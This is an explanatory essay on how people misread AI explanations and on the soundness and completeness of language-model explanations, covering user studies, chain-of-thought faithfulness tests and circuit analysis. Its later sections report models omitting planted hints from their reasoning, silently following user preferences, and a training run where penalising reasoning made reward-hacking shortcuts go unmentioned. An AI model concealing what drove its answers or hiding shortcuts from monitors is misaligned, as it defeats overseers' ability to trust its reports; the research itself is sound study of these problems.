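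### Can an unsupported guess be reasonable?

Xuan and colleagues counted answers of "true" and "false" as misinterpretations whenever the explanation didn't settle the question. But people often have to guess from incomplete information, and a guess that is true of the model isn't a false belief. If many of the guesses were correct, the study overstates how badly people misunderstood the models.

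Judging by the statements, this objection seems fair for some of the results. One statement was that raising a person's BMI and age would increase the decision tree's predicted risk of diabetes. The bar chart of importance didn't show whether this was true. Most people know that diabetes is more common among older and heavier people, and a model trained on real patients has probably learned this too. Someone who answered "true" didn't follow the instruction to rely on the explanation, but may have been right about the model.

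With the counterfactual, participants had to judge whether the two features it mentioned were the most influential. A search for the smallest change that reverses a prediction tends to favour features with strong effects, so a feature's inclusion was some evidence of its influence. The refused applicant could likewise guess correctly that debt matters more than income in her case, since no change in her income alone would have helped. But she couldn't use the counterfactual to compare debt with savings. If the lender had told her about savings instead, she might have concluded that they counted most against her, even though her SHAP value for debt is more than twice as large.

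The objection is weakest for the decision surface, where someone picking two of the seven features at random has a 1 in 21 chance of choosing the two most important. For the tree, which used only three features, the chance is 1 in 3. Medical knowledge was also less useful than participants might have expected, because the researchers had trained both models on diabetes data but presented them as predicting heart, kidney and bowel disease as well. A participant who knew what predicts heart disease could therefore still be wrong about which features the model used.

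Even good guesses depend on the model behaving as people expect. A reader who knows that older people tend to earn more could guess a lot about the census model, but not that it gave special treatment to people aged 38. The participants in the music study who assumed that the recommender considered the singer's voice made a sensible guess, but they were wrong. People often need an explanation because the model might be doing something strange, which is when common sense is least reliable.

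The study by Xuan and colleagues is therefore good evidence that people don't separate the information in an explanation from what they add to it, but weaker evidence about how many ended up with false beliefs. The loan study avoids this problem by comparing people's predictions with the model's outputs, but it lacked a group that saw no explanations, so it can't show where the mistakes came from.

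A better test would judge each answer against both the explanation and the model:

1. Use a model simple enough for the researchers to know whether any statement about it is true.
2. Write statements that the explanation doesn't settle. Make half of them true of the model and half false, and include some in each half that go against common sense.
3. Show the explanation to one group. Tell another group only what the model predicts and which features it uses.
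4. Ask everyone how likely each statement is to be true of the model, from 0 to 100%.
5. Ask the people who saw the explanation, as a separate question, whether it settles the statement.

If people who saw the explanation judged these statements more accurately than people who didn't, their inferences would be helping them on balance, even if they couldn't distinguish those inferences from what the explanation said. If they were equally accurate but more certain, the explanation would have made them overconfident. If they were less accurate, it would have given them false beliefs.

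For the lender, the most revealing question would be how likely the model is to approve someone with low savings, high income and low debt. The man with the income rule would at first be almost certain of approval, and he would be right. If his estimate fell to 60% after he read that the model approves everyone with high savings, the explanation would have made him doubt something true, and if it fell to 5%, he would now be almost certain of something false. On the three-way question used by Xuan and colleagues, he would get full marks if his doubt led him to choose "cannot infer", even though he had been right before he read the explanation.

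## Designing explanations that prevent or correct wrong assumptions

Designers can prevent some wrong assumptions by carefully choosing what to include in an explanation and how to present it. Once a reader has formed a wrong belief, better content may not correct it, because the reader can interpret that content to fit the belief.

### Letting people correct the model

Members of the research group that ran the music study used its findings to write design principles for programs that learn from their users. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposed that a program should explain each prediction and let the user correct the reasons behind it. For example, if an email program files a colleague's message about hockey under "work", the user could tell it that the word "hockey" matters more than the sender.

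Three of the principles are that an explanation should be sound, be complete, and not overwhelm people. The remaining principles concern corrections. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself, undo them, rely on the program to follow them, and see what each one does, even if the effect is small.

The researchers applied these principles in EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email inbox and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball. Its classifier gives each folder a score and chooses the higher one:

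folder score = share of sorted messages in that folder × frequency of the message's first word in that folder × frequency of its second word × …

Suppose "Stanley" makes up 2% of the words in the hockey folder and 1% of the words in the baseball folder. If the folders are equally large, a message containing only that word goes to hockey. But if the baseball folder holds 80% of the sorted messages, baseball scores 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and hockey scores 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, so the message goes to baseball.

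EluciDebug showed both parts of this calculation for every message. It drew words larger the more strongly they favoured one folder, and it compared the folder sizes in a bar chart. People in the music study had neglected the separate overview of the method, so the researchers built the overview into EluciDebug's explanation of each prediction. Users could also drag a bar to change how much a word counted towards a folder.

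The researchers kept the explanation short by limiting the classifier itself to ten words at the start, after finding that it was no more accurate with 50. Users could then add or remove words. A classifier like this can use thousands of words, and showing only the ten most important would have made the explanation incomplete.

Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience spent 30 minutes trying to make the sorting as accurate as possible. Forty used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations, which they could teach only by sorting messages themselves. Everyone then saw three short messages that a similar classifier had learned from, and had to say where it would put 12 new ones and why. The researchers scored only the reasons:

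| What decided the folder | Maximum score | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A word obviously related to the topic | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| A word with no obvious relation to it | 8 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| The sizes of the folders | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

In total, people who had used the explanations scored 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the others. Most of the gain came from words that people wouldn't have guessed. However, during this test the researchers gave the explanation group a chart of the important words, like the one in the program. Some of the gain may come from reading the chart rather than from what people had learned in the previous half hour.

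Most people in both groups got none of the questions about the effect of folder size right, although EluciDebug had displayed this effect for every message. Both folders had started with five messages, so their sizes made no difference at first. People could also change a word's importance directly, but could change a folder's size only by sorting more messages. Perhaps they learned most about the parts they could control. The experiment can't show this, because no group had explanations without the controls.

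The explanation group's classifiers were also more accurate, scoring 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 for the other group's. People in the explanation group sorted an average of 47 messages, compared with 182 in the other group, and didn't report a higher workload. But when the researchers recalculated the scores using every word in the sorted messages, the group without explanations did better, with 0.94 against 0.87. People who understand a model better won't necessarily improve it more than people who give it more examples.

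### Starting with a rule and adding exceptions

To explain a model that predicts house prices, *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) first gives a simple formula for typical houses and then describes how larger houses differ. Physics students similarly learn Newton's laws before relativity, which corrects those laws for very high speeds.

For houses under 2,500 square feet, the formula added $95,000 per 1,000 square feet. For larger houses, it added another $120,000 per 1,000 square feet, making $215,000. It treated the number of bathrooms, the quality grade and the age in the same way:

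price of a typical house = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

price of a large house = new constant + (w₁ + d₁)x₁ + (w₂ + d₂)x₂ + (w₃ + d₃)x₃ + (w₄ + d₄)x₄

Here *x* is a feature's value, *w* is its basic rate and *d* is the change for large houses. The training method penalised every nonzero change, so it kept a change only if doing so brought the formula noticeably closer to the model. People therefore had fewer numbers to remember.

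This made the explanation slightly less sound. Its prices differed from the model's by $53,800 on average, compared with $48,500 for two entirely separate formulas and $68,400 for a single formula for all houses. A new formula for each house was closest, at $32,400, but nobody could remember that many formulas.

The researchers gave 160 people one of these four kinds of explanation and asked them to predict the model's price for 30 houses. For each house, people first guessed without seeing an explanation, so they had to use what they remembered from earlier explanations. People given the single formula were off by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups. People given the basic formula and its changes were about as accurate as people given two separate formulas, but faster. The basic-formula-and-changes and single-formula groups averaged 46.8 seconds per house,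 while the other two groups averaged 55.7.

The poor result for the single formula is surprising because it had the fewest numbers to learn. The formula was less accurate than the others, but not by enough to account directly for the whole difference. People may have started ignoring it after seeing how often it disagreed with the model, as some did with the simplified explanations in the music study.

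These participants were probably better with numbers than most people, since another 336 had failed the screening questions. The study supports describing exceptions as changes to a familiar rule. But participants saw small and large houses in a random order, so the study didn't test whether people should master the rule before they hear about the exceptions.

The lender could use this approach for the man with the income rule, who predicts 80 of the 100 decisions correctly. It could tell him that income usually decides the matter, with two exceptions:

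- The model refuses people with a high income if they have high debt and low savings.
- It approves people with a low income if they have high savings.

Each exception corrects ten of his predictions, so he would go from 80 correct to 90 to 100. Without the word "usually" and the number of exceptions, he might stop after the first sentence and believe he knew the whole rule.

### Adding context

Feature attributions leave readers to guess why a feature matters, whether it matters in the same way for other people, and what else the model might use. Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, tried supplying this information for a model that set car-insurance prices. They added three kinds of context to a screen of attributions:

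- an introduction to how the system set prices and how to read the attributions
- a note from an insurance expert on how each feature can affect prices in general
- a card stating that the model didn't use the customer's gender

The card about gender states outright what the model ignores, which the list of inputs in the music study didn't do.

Eighty people, who could see the screen throughout, marked 22 statements about one customer's price as true, false or "I don't know". Those given the added context got an average of 15.49 right, compared with 14.34 for those without it. If context had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time, so the result is encouraging but inconclusive. The study was also too small to show which of the three kinds of context helped.

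Half of the participants could explore the explanation, for example by seeing what the price would have been with a different car. This made them more satisfied but didn't improve their understanding. They averaged 14.68 correct answers, compared with 15.13 for the other participants. An earlier experiment by Cheng and co-workers found that interaction improved understanding but not satisfaction. Exploring gives people access to more information, but they may not look for the facts that would correct their wrong assumptions.

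### Why misreadings survive the right information

In a 2026 study of credit scores, Xuan and colleagues examined what happens when people misread an explanation and then receive the missing information. The nine people they interviewed first had only one explanation at a time, and rarely noticed when it couldn't answer a question. All nine used the ICE curves to judge which features had mattered most. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and four used the attribution to predict what would happen if a feature changed.

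The researchers then put all three explanations on one screen, which together contained the answer to every question. Even so, people didn't reliably correct their wrong assumptions. They tended to choose a favourite explanation and keep using it for questions it couldn't answer. One person had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the attribution gave a similar ranking, and took this as proof that the curves were the right way to rank them. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and ignored it.

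A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't solve the problem either. One participant assumed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones, and still thought so after reading about attributions. The chatbot gave the right information but didn't explain why the inference was wrong.

Xuan and colleagues call these explanations leaky, by analogy with leaky abstractions in software. A programmer can treat a file on a distant computer as if it were on her own, until the connection fails and she needs to know how the two differ. Similarly, someone can read an explanation correctly without knowing how it was made, until they ask a question beyond its scope. To recognize this limit, they would need to know details that the explanation leaves out. Otherwise, they fill the gap with assumptions.

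The lender's ICE curves show how this can happen. The refused applicant's curves for savings and debt both jump from refusal to approval, so she might conclude the two contributed equally to her refusal. But her attribution for debt is more than twice the one for savings. Both explanations are correct. The curves change one feature and keep her other features fixed, while the attribution compares her with the average applicant. Without knowing this, she can't tell why the two disagree.

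Nine interviews are too few to show how common these mistakes are. Participants had also just defended their first answers aloud to a researcher, which may have made them more reluctant to change their minds. Still, the interviews give reason to doubt that showing people many accurate charts will correct their mistakes.

### Refuting the wrong inference

Teachers face a similar problem with students' misconceptions. According to research that Xuan and colleagues cite, people don't simply erase an old belief when they learn something new. They are more likely to revise it if they hold both ideas in mind at once and see the conflict. A refutation text therefore states the misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct account. Rich and colleagues found in 2017 that people revised their misconceptions more successfully when they received an explanation of why they were wrong than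 when they learned only that they were wrong.

For the man who thinks income alone decides approval, a refutation might be: "A high income doesn't guarantee approval, and you can get approved without one. The model also uses savings and debt." This is harder to dismiss as a rare exception than a sentence that mentions only savings.

Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot called Explanation Navigator to do something similar. It starts with one explanation on the screen and handles each question in four steps:

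1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If it can't, say so and explain why.
4. Show another explanation that can answer the question, and explain why it is suitable.

In the third step, the chatbot discloses the scope of the explanation, and in the fourth it supplies a complementary one. If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot explains that the curve shows the effect of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, so it can't rank their contributions. It then shows a feature attribution. The chatbot mentions only the limit relevant to the question, so the reader doesn't have to read a long list of warnings.

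A language model interprets the questions using notes on each explanation's purpose, method and limits. Ordinary software calculates the charts, so the language model can't invent the numbers. The model can still misinterpret a question. In a check of 100 questions from the trial below, it chose a suitable tool for 83.

### The trial with 316 people

The researchers then tested the system online with 316 people, each of whom saw either attributions or ICE curves. One group received only the explanation and a short description of it. Another used a version of the chatbot that disclosed limits but didn't show complementary explanations, and a third used the full system.

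After studying two sample applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones, with the chatbot no longer available. Four of the questions could be answered from the explanation, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Disclosure and complementary explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attribution: recognised unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
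| Attribution: correct on answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| ICE curves: recognised unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Average time for the whole study, in minutes | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

Scope disclosure significantly improved people's recognition of unanswerable questions, and adding a complementary explanation improved it further. Even with the full system, people failed to recognize more than a third of these questions.

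People who saw attributions rated them as less detailed when the chatbot only pointed out their limits than when there was no chatbot. This drop disappeared when the chatbot also showed another explanation.

For attributions, people using the chatbot learned to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just choosing "cannot tell" more often for every question. If they had chosen it indiscriminately, they would have got more of the answerable questions wrong, but they got more of them right. With the full system, they chose "cannot tell" for 65.7% of the unanswerable questions. They answered 80.4% of the answerable ones correctly, so they chose "cannot tell" for at most 19.6% of those. People in the earlier study of 200 participants had barely managed to tell the two kinds of question apart.

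The evidence is less clear for ICE curves. Accuracy on answerable questions rose by 13.4 percentage points with the full system. The paper gives no separate figure for disclosure alone, but the overall scores imply a slight fall, from about 76% to 72%. Some of the benefit of disclosure alone could therefore come from greater caution among people who saw ICE curves. These estimates may be unreliable, however, because some of the overall scores for attributions don't match their component scores.

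### Other reasons for the improvement

People who used a chatbot spent five or six minutes longer on the study than those without one, which may explain some of their advantage. Time is much less likely to explain the difference between the two chatbot groups, since their average times differed by only half a minute.

The instructions may also have helped. Before people used either chatbot, the researchers told them to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show. They also suggested questions that closely resembled some on the test, such as whether the chart described one applicant or many. The group without a chatbot knew that a quiz would ask whether the explanation gave enough information, but wasn't told to look for its limits while studying the examples. A single sentence with that advice might have produced part of the improvement without a chatbot.

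In the trial of 316 people, no group received complementary explanations without scope disclosure. The researchers left this version out because it hadn't reliably corrected people in nine interviews. That is weak grounds for omitting a group. The trial shows that adding complementary explanations to disclosure helps, but not whether people who receive those explanations still need the disclosure.

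To find out, researchers could give each of four groups a different chatbot for the same length of time, with identical instructions to look for limits. The first chatbot would provide disclosure, the second would provide complementary explanations, and the third would provide both. The fourth would only answer questions within the original explanation's scope.

The trial also didn't measure what people believed before they used the chatbot, so the chatbot may have prevented misreadings more than it corrected them. And the trial didn't test what people learned about the credit model from the complementary explanations. Someone could learn that an ICE curve doesn't rank features and still be wrong about which feature mattered most. The trial is good evidence that this kind of help improves people's reading of an explanation, but it doesn't show how much the help improves their mental model.

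### Choosing a complementary explanation

A year earlier, Xuan and colleagues had proposed four criteria for choosing a second explanation to go with the first:

- **Novelty:** it should add something that the first leaves out.
- **Granularity:** it can describe the model at a different level, such as one case instead of all cases.
- **Non-redundancy:** it shouldn't repeat much of the first.
- **Coherency:** it should have enough in common with the first for readers to connect them.

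The criteria conflict. A list of decision rules and a counterfactual overlap too much, because both show which feature values lead to which result. A counterfactual has too little in common with a ranking of features across all cases, because the counterfactual concerns a single person and the ranking concerns the whole model. The researchers recommend pairing a counterfactual with an attribution for the same person.

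Their example is a model that predicts the risk of a heart attack. An attribution might show that cholesterol contributed most to a patient's risk, and he might wrongly conclude that lowering his cholesterol would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual could show that lower blood pressure combined with more exercise would change the prediction. The counterfactual alone might make him think that blood pressure and exercise had contributed most, but the attribution would correct that mistake.

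They also expressed the criteria as a formula. If H(Y) is the amount of understandable information in the second explanation, and I(X;Y) is the amount it shares with the first, then:

information gain = H(Y) − I(X;Y)

A good pair has a large gain, but the shared information shouldn't fall to zero. The formula makes the compromise clear, but a designer would struggle to calculate it. The paper suggests estimating the amount of information from measures such as an explanation's length and the number of features, but doesn't give a single way to combine them. The best estimate would also depend on the reader, since an explanation that informs an engineer may mean nothing to an applicant.

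Xuan and colleagues didn't test any of these pairs on users, and the later interviews give some reason to doubt that they work. The participant who kept misreading a counterfactual after learning about attributions had received the recommended pair. Another participant was confused that a local ranking of features differed from the global one shown beside it. The criteria are useful for finding candidate pairs, but designers should also explain how the two explanations differ and then check that readers have understood.

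### A procedure for designers

The following procedure combines the parts of this research with the best support. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Find out what the reader wants to know. The refused applicant wants to know what would have got her approved.
2. Choose an explanation that can answer this question. An attribution can't, but counterfactuals can. The lender should mention both low debt and high savings, because either would have been enough and she might otherwise assume that only debt mattered.
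3. Show a draft to a few people and ask what they conclude from it and why. Some might think that low debt is enough for everyone.
4. Refute the common mistakes. Say what doesn't follow, explain why, and supply the correct information.
5. Test the new version on different people, and compare them with people who spend as long on the first draft.

After the fourth step, the lender's letter might read:

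> We would have approved you if you had high savings or low debt, with everything else unchanged. Low debt would have been enough for you because you have a high income, but it isn't enough for everyone. We approve anyone with high savings, and anyone with both a high income and low debt. We refuse everyone else. We consider only savings, income and debt.

The letter can include the whole rule because the model is simple. A lender with a more complicated model could instead describe only how the model treats the applicants most like her, and say that the description doesn't apply to others.

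Asking people whether they like an explanation isn't enough to tell whether it helps them. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. After each practice case, some received useful explanations, some received explanations with no new information, and others received none. People given the uninformative explanations were as satisfied as those given the useful ones, but made significantly larger errors on the test that followed.

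The lender should instead ask readers to predict decisions for applicants who would expose particular false beliefs. Four applicants are enough to distinguish the beliefs in the earlier examples. The table shows whether someone with each belief would predict the decision correctly:

| Savings, income, debt | Model's decision | Only high income counts | Only high savings count | Only low debt counts | Everyone needs high income and low debt |
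|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high, high | Refused | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| High, low, high | Approved | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Low, low, low | Refused | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Low, high, low | Approved | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |

Each belief produces a different pattern of mistakes, so the lender can see which belief its letter didn't correct. The lender should also include a question that people can't answer from the letter, such as whether savings or debt did more to separate her from the average applicant. Because someone guessing at random has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four decisions right, the lender should also ask people for their reasons.

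## Soundness and completeness in explanations of language models

The lender could write its letter because people could read its whole model. Nobody can read a large language model that way, because it uses billions of adjustable numbers to produce text. Developers' two main substitutes are having the model explain its answers in words and tracing part of the calculation inside it.

### True sentences that leave out the reason

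Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose a model picks option C in a chemistry question. Someone then asks the same question but adds that a Stanford professor favours B, and the model picks B. Its chain of thought gives three correct facts about B but doesn't mention the professor.

The chemistry facts are true, but the reasoning is sound only if they helped to produce the answer. If they did, and the professor's opinion only steered the model towards facts that favour B, the reasoning is sound but badly incomplete. If the opinion settled the answer and the facts made no difference, presenting them as reasons is unsound. Either way, a reader would wrongly believe that the model would have chosen B without the professor's opinion.

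### Planting a hint

Turpin and co-workers showed in 2023 that biased prompts could change models' answers without any mention of the bias in the written reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a test of this kind with four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
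4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the variation.

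The higher figures don't show that models have become more open. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in the new test. The result also depends heavily on who judges the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, and compared it with a keyword search backed up by three other models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and other models |
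|---|---:|---:|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's belief, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A response that mentions the professor's opinion and then gives a separate argument for B passes the keyword search but may fail Claude's check.

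Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero.

An AI agent can also pick up hints from material that it retrieves, such as a user's emails. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They put the user's political or ethical leanings either in the user's message or in the result of a search, and either stated them or left the model to infer them. They then calculated how often a model followed the user's preference silently:

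silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision to do so)

If a model follows the preference in half of its answers and admits it in 40% of those, then it follows the preference without admitting it in 30% of all its answers. Every model recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a search result or when the model had to infer it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably help.

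Some of the explanations may leave out a decision to match the user's preference because the model never made one. Each question had two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's preference, so some probably matched by coincidence.

There is less public evidence about the most capable models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommended that developers report five measures, including scores on a set of faithfulness tests. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each reported some of these, but not all. OpenAI disclosed that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

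### Unsound, or only incomplete?

A missing hint proves that the reasoning is incomplete. To find out whether it is also unsound, researchers have to test whether the model relied on the reasoning it wrote. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by editing the reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and checking whether the answer changed. Models relied heavily on their reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

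Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied a similar test to reasoning that omitted a hint. They replaced all of the reasoning with three dots. More than 20% of the answers changed in many of their experiments, and 60% changed in one. The model had relied on the reasoning for those answers, even though the reasoning omitted the hint. The other answers stayed the same, which suggests that the reasoning mattered little to them.

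They also checked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more attempts. If *c* of *n* samples of reasoning mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen samples does so is:

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If two samples out of ten mention the hint, there is a 20% chance that a single sample mentions it and a 78% chance that at least one of five does. With 16 samples, the chance was almost 90% for Google's small Gemma 3 model when the hint was the professor's opinion, but below 50% for two Llama models. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was a data tag or a pattern of black squares.

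Zaman and Srivastava concluded that much apparent unfaithfulness is really incompleteness. This distinction does little to help a user who reads one sample and never learns about the professor. It is more useful to a developer, who might be able to fix an incomplete explanation by asking for a longer one.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports related problems that occur without them. It describes models that gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time.

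### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

Training can make written reasoning less complete. Developers train models partly by scoring their work, and a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

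Over the same run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who monitored only the words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the scoring ignored the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Google's products take shortcuts without mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented it as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

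### Predicting other answers from an explanation

Hint tests check for one omission that the researcher already knows about. Yanda Chen had earlier worked on a broader test of what a reader can predict from an explanation. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would expect the model to say the same about pork belly, but when asked, GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

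Chen and colleagues call the quality they were testing counterfactual simulatability. They had language models write related questions for each explanation. Readers then worked out which answer the explanation implied, or marked the question as one it didn't settle. The researchers dropped the unsettled questions and calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = questions where the reader's inference matches the model's answer ÷ questions the reader could settle

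generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions the reader could settle

Precision is related to soundness, and generality to completeness. The lender's model shows how they differ. Count two applicants as one-third similar for each of the three features they share, and include each of the eight possible kinds of applicant once:

| Explanation | Precision | Kinds of applicant settled | Generality |
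|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model approves anyone with high income and low debt | 100% | 2 | 0.33 |
| It approves anyone with high savings | 100% | 4 | 0.44 |
| The full rule | 100% | 8 | 0.57 |

Even the full rule scores only 0.57, because generality measures how varied the settled cases are, and real cases always have something in common. The score is useful for comparing explanations, but it isn't the share of the model that an explanation describes. Precision can fall even when an explanation is sound, if readers infer things outside its scope. The researchers limited this by telling readers to infer only what followed from the explanation and common sense.

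On yes-or-no questions that required several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, compared with about 77% for the older GPT-3.5. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than a justification written afterwards. Precision was almost unrelated to generality, or to how plausible people found the explanation (a correlation of 0.01). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more accurate guides to its behaviour.

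These scores don't show how much an explanation adds, because a reader might have guessed the model's other answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured the gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in one or two features. Five other language models were the readers. Every model's explanations helped, removing between 11% and 37% of the readers' errors. For comparison, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% removes 25% of errors. The explanations also helped more than those a different model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models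 lack.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

People seem to gain less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of only 5%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

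The two studies used different questions and models, so the gap between 5% and the figures for AI readers doesn't prove people are worse at using explanations. The volunteers' comments suggest one reason for the small gain. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, but at other times a convincing detail misled them. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. As in the loan study, people became much surer of their understanding than their predictions justified.

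### Circuits inside a model

Researchers can study a model's components instead of relying on the model's own account. Many language models contain attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a particular task.

The best-known example concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained the model's ability to do this by describing a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), "name-mover" heads produce the right name and "S-inhibition" heads suppress the wrong one.

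Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. Let F(X) be the average lead of "Mary" over "John" in the model's scores when only the components in X work normally. To switch off the others, researchers replace their outputs with average values. If M is the whole model, C is the circuit and K is any group of components in the circuit, then:

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M). The circuit does the task about as well as the whole model.
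- **Completeness:** F(C without K) is close to F(M without K), for every K. The circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- **Minimality:** for every component *v* in C, there is some K for which F(C without K) differs clearly from F(C without K and *v*). Every component matters in at least some situation.

Suppose head A gives "Mary" a lead of 3 points. Head B is a backup that does nothing while A works, but gives "Mary" a lead of 2 points if A is off. A researcher proposes a circuit that contains only A:

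| | Whole model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything on | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A off | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful but incomplete. An engineer who trusted it would expect removing A to eliminate the behaviour, but two thirds of it would remain. Adding B makes the circuit complete. Removing B alone changes nothing, but B still passes the minimality test because removing it after A lowers the lead from 2 to 0. GPT-2 small has real backup heads of this kind.

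These definitions are narrower than the ones for other explanations. A circuit can be complete for the task of choosing between two names and still leave out nearly everything else the model does. Circuit faithfulness compares outputs, much as a surrogate's agreement score does. The completeness test provides better evidence that the circuit works the same way as the model.

Researchers can carry out the completeness test only in part, because a circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million possible groups of heads to remove. Wang and colleagues found that the three criteria supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it. GPT-2 small gets only about 80% of these sentences right, so a circuit that explains its successes may not explain its mistakes.

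A circuit may also fail on slightly different sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. On the usual faithfulness scale, a score of 1 means that a circuit matches the model. One circuit, found with sentences about two people, scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three, so it was poor even on the kind of sentence used to find it.

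### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which map how a model produced one particular output. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might first activate something that represents Texas, and then combine it with "capital" to get Austin. Making the graph takes several steps:

1. Train a replacement for parts of the model, built from units that tend to stand for recognisable things, such as Texas.
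2. Run it on the prompt. Wherever its calculation differs from the original model's, add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. Draw arrows between the units that are active, and calculate how much each contributes directly to the next.
4. Estimate each unit's total influence on the output along all the paths, and remove the units and arrows with the least.
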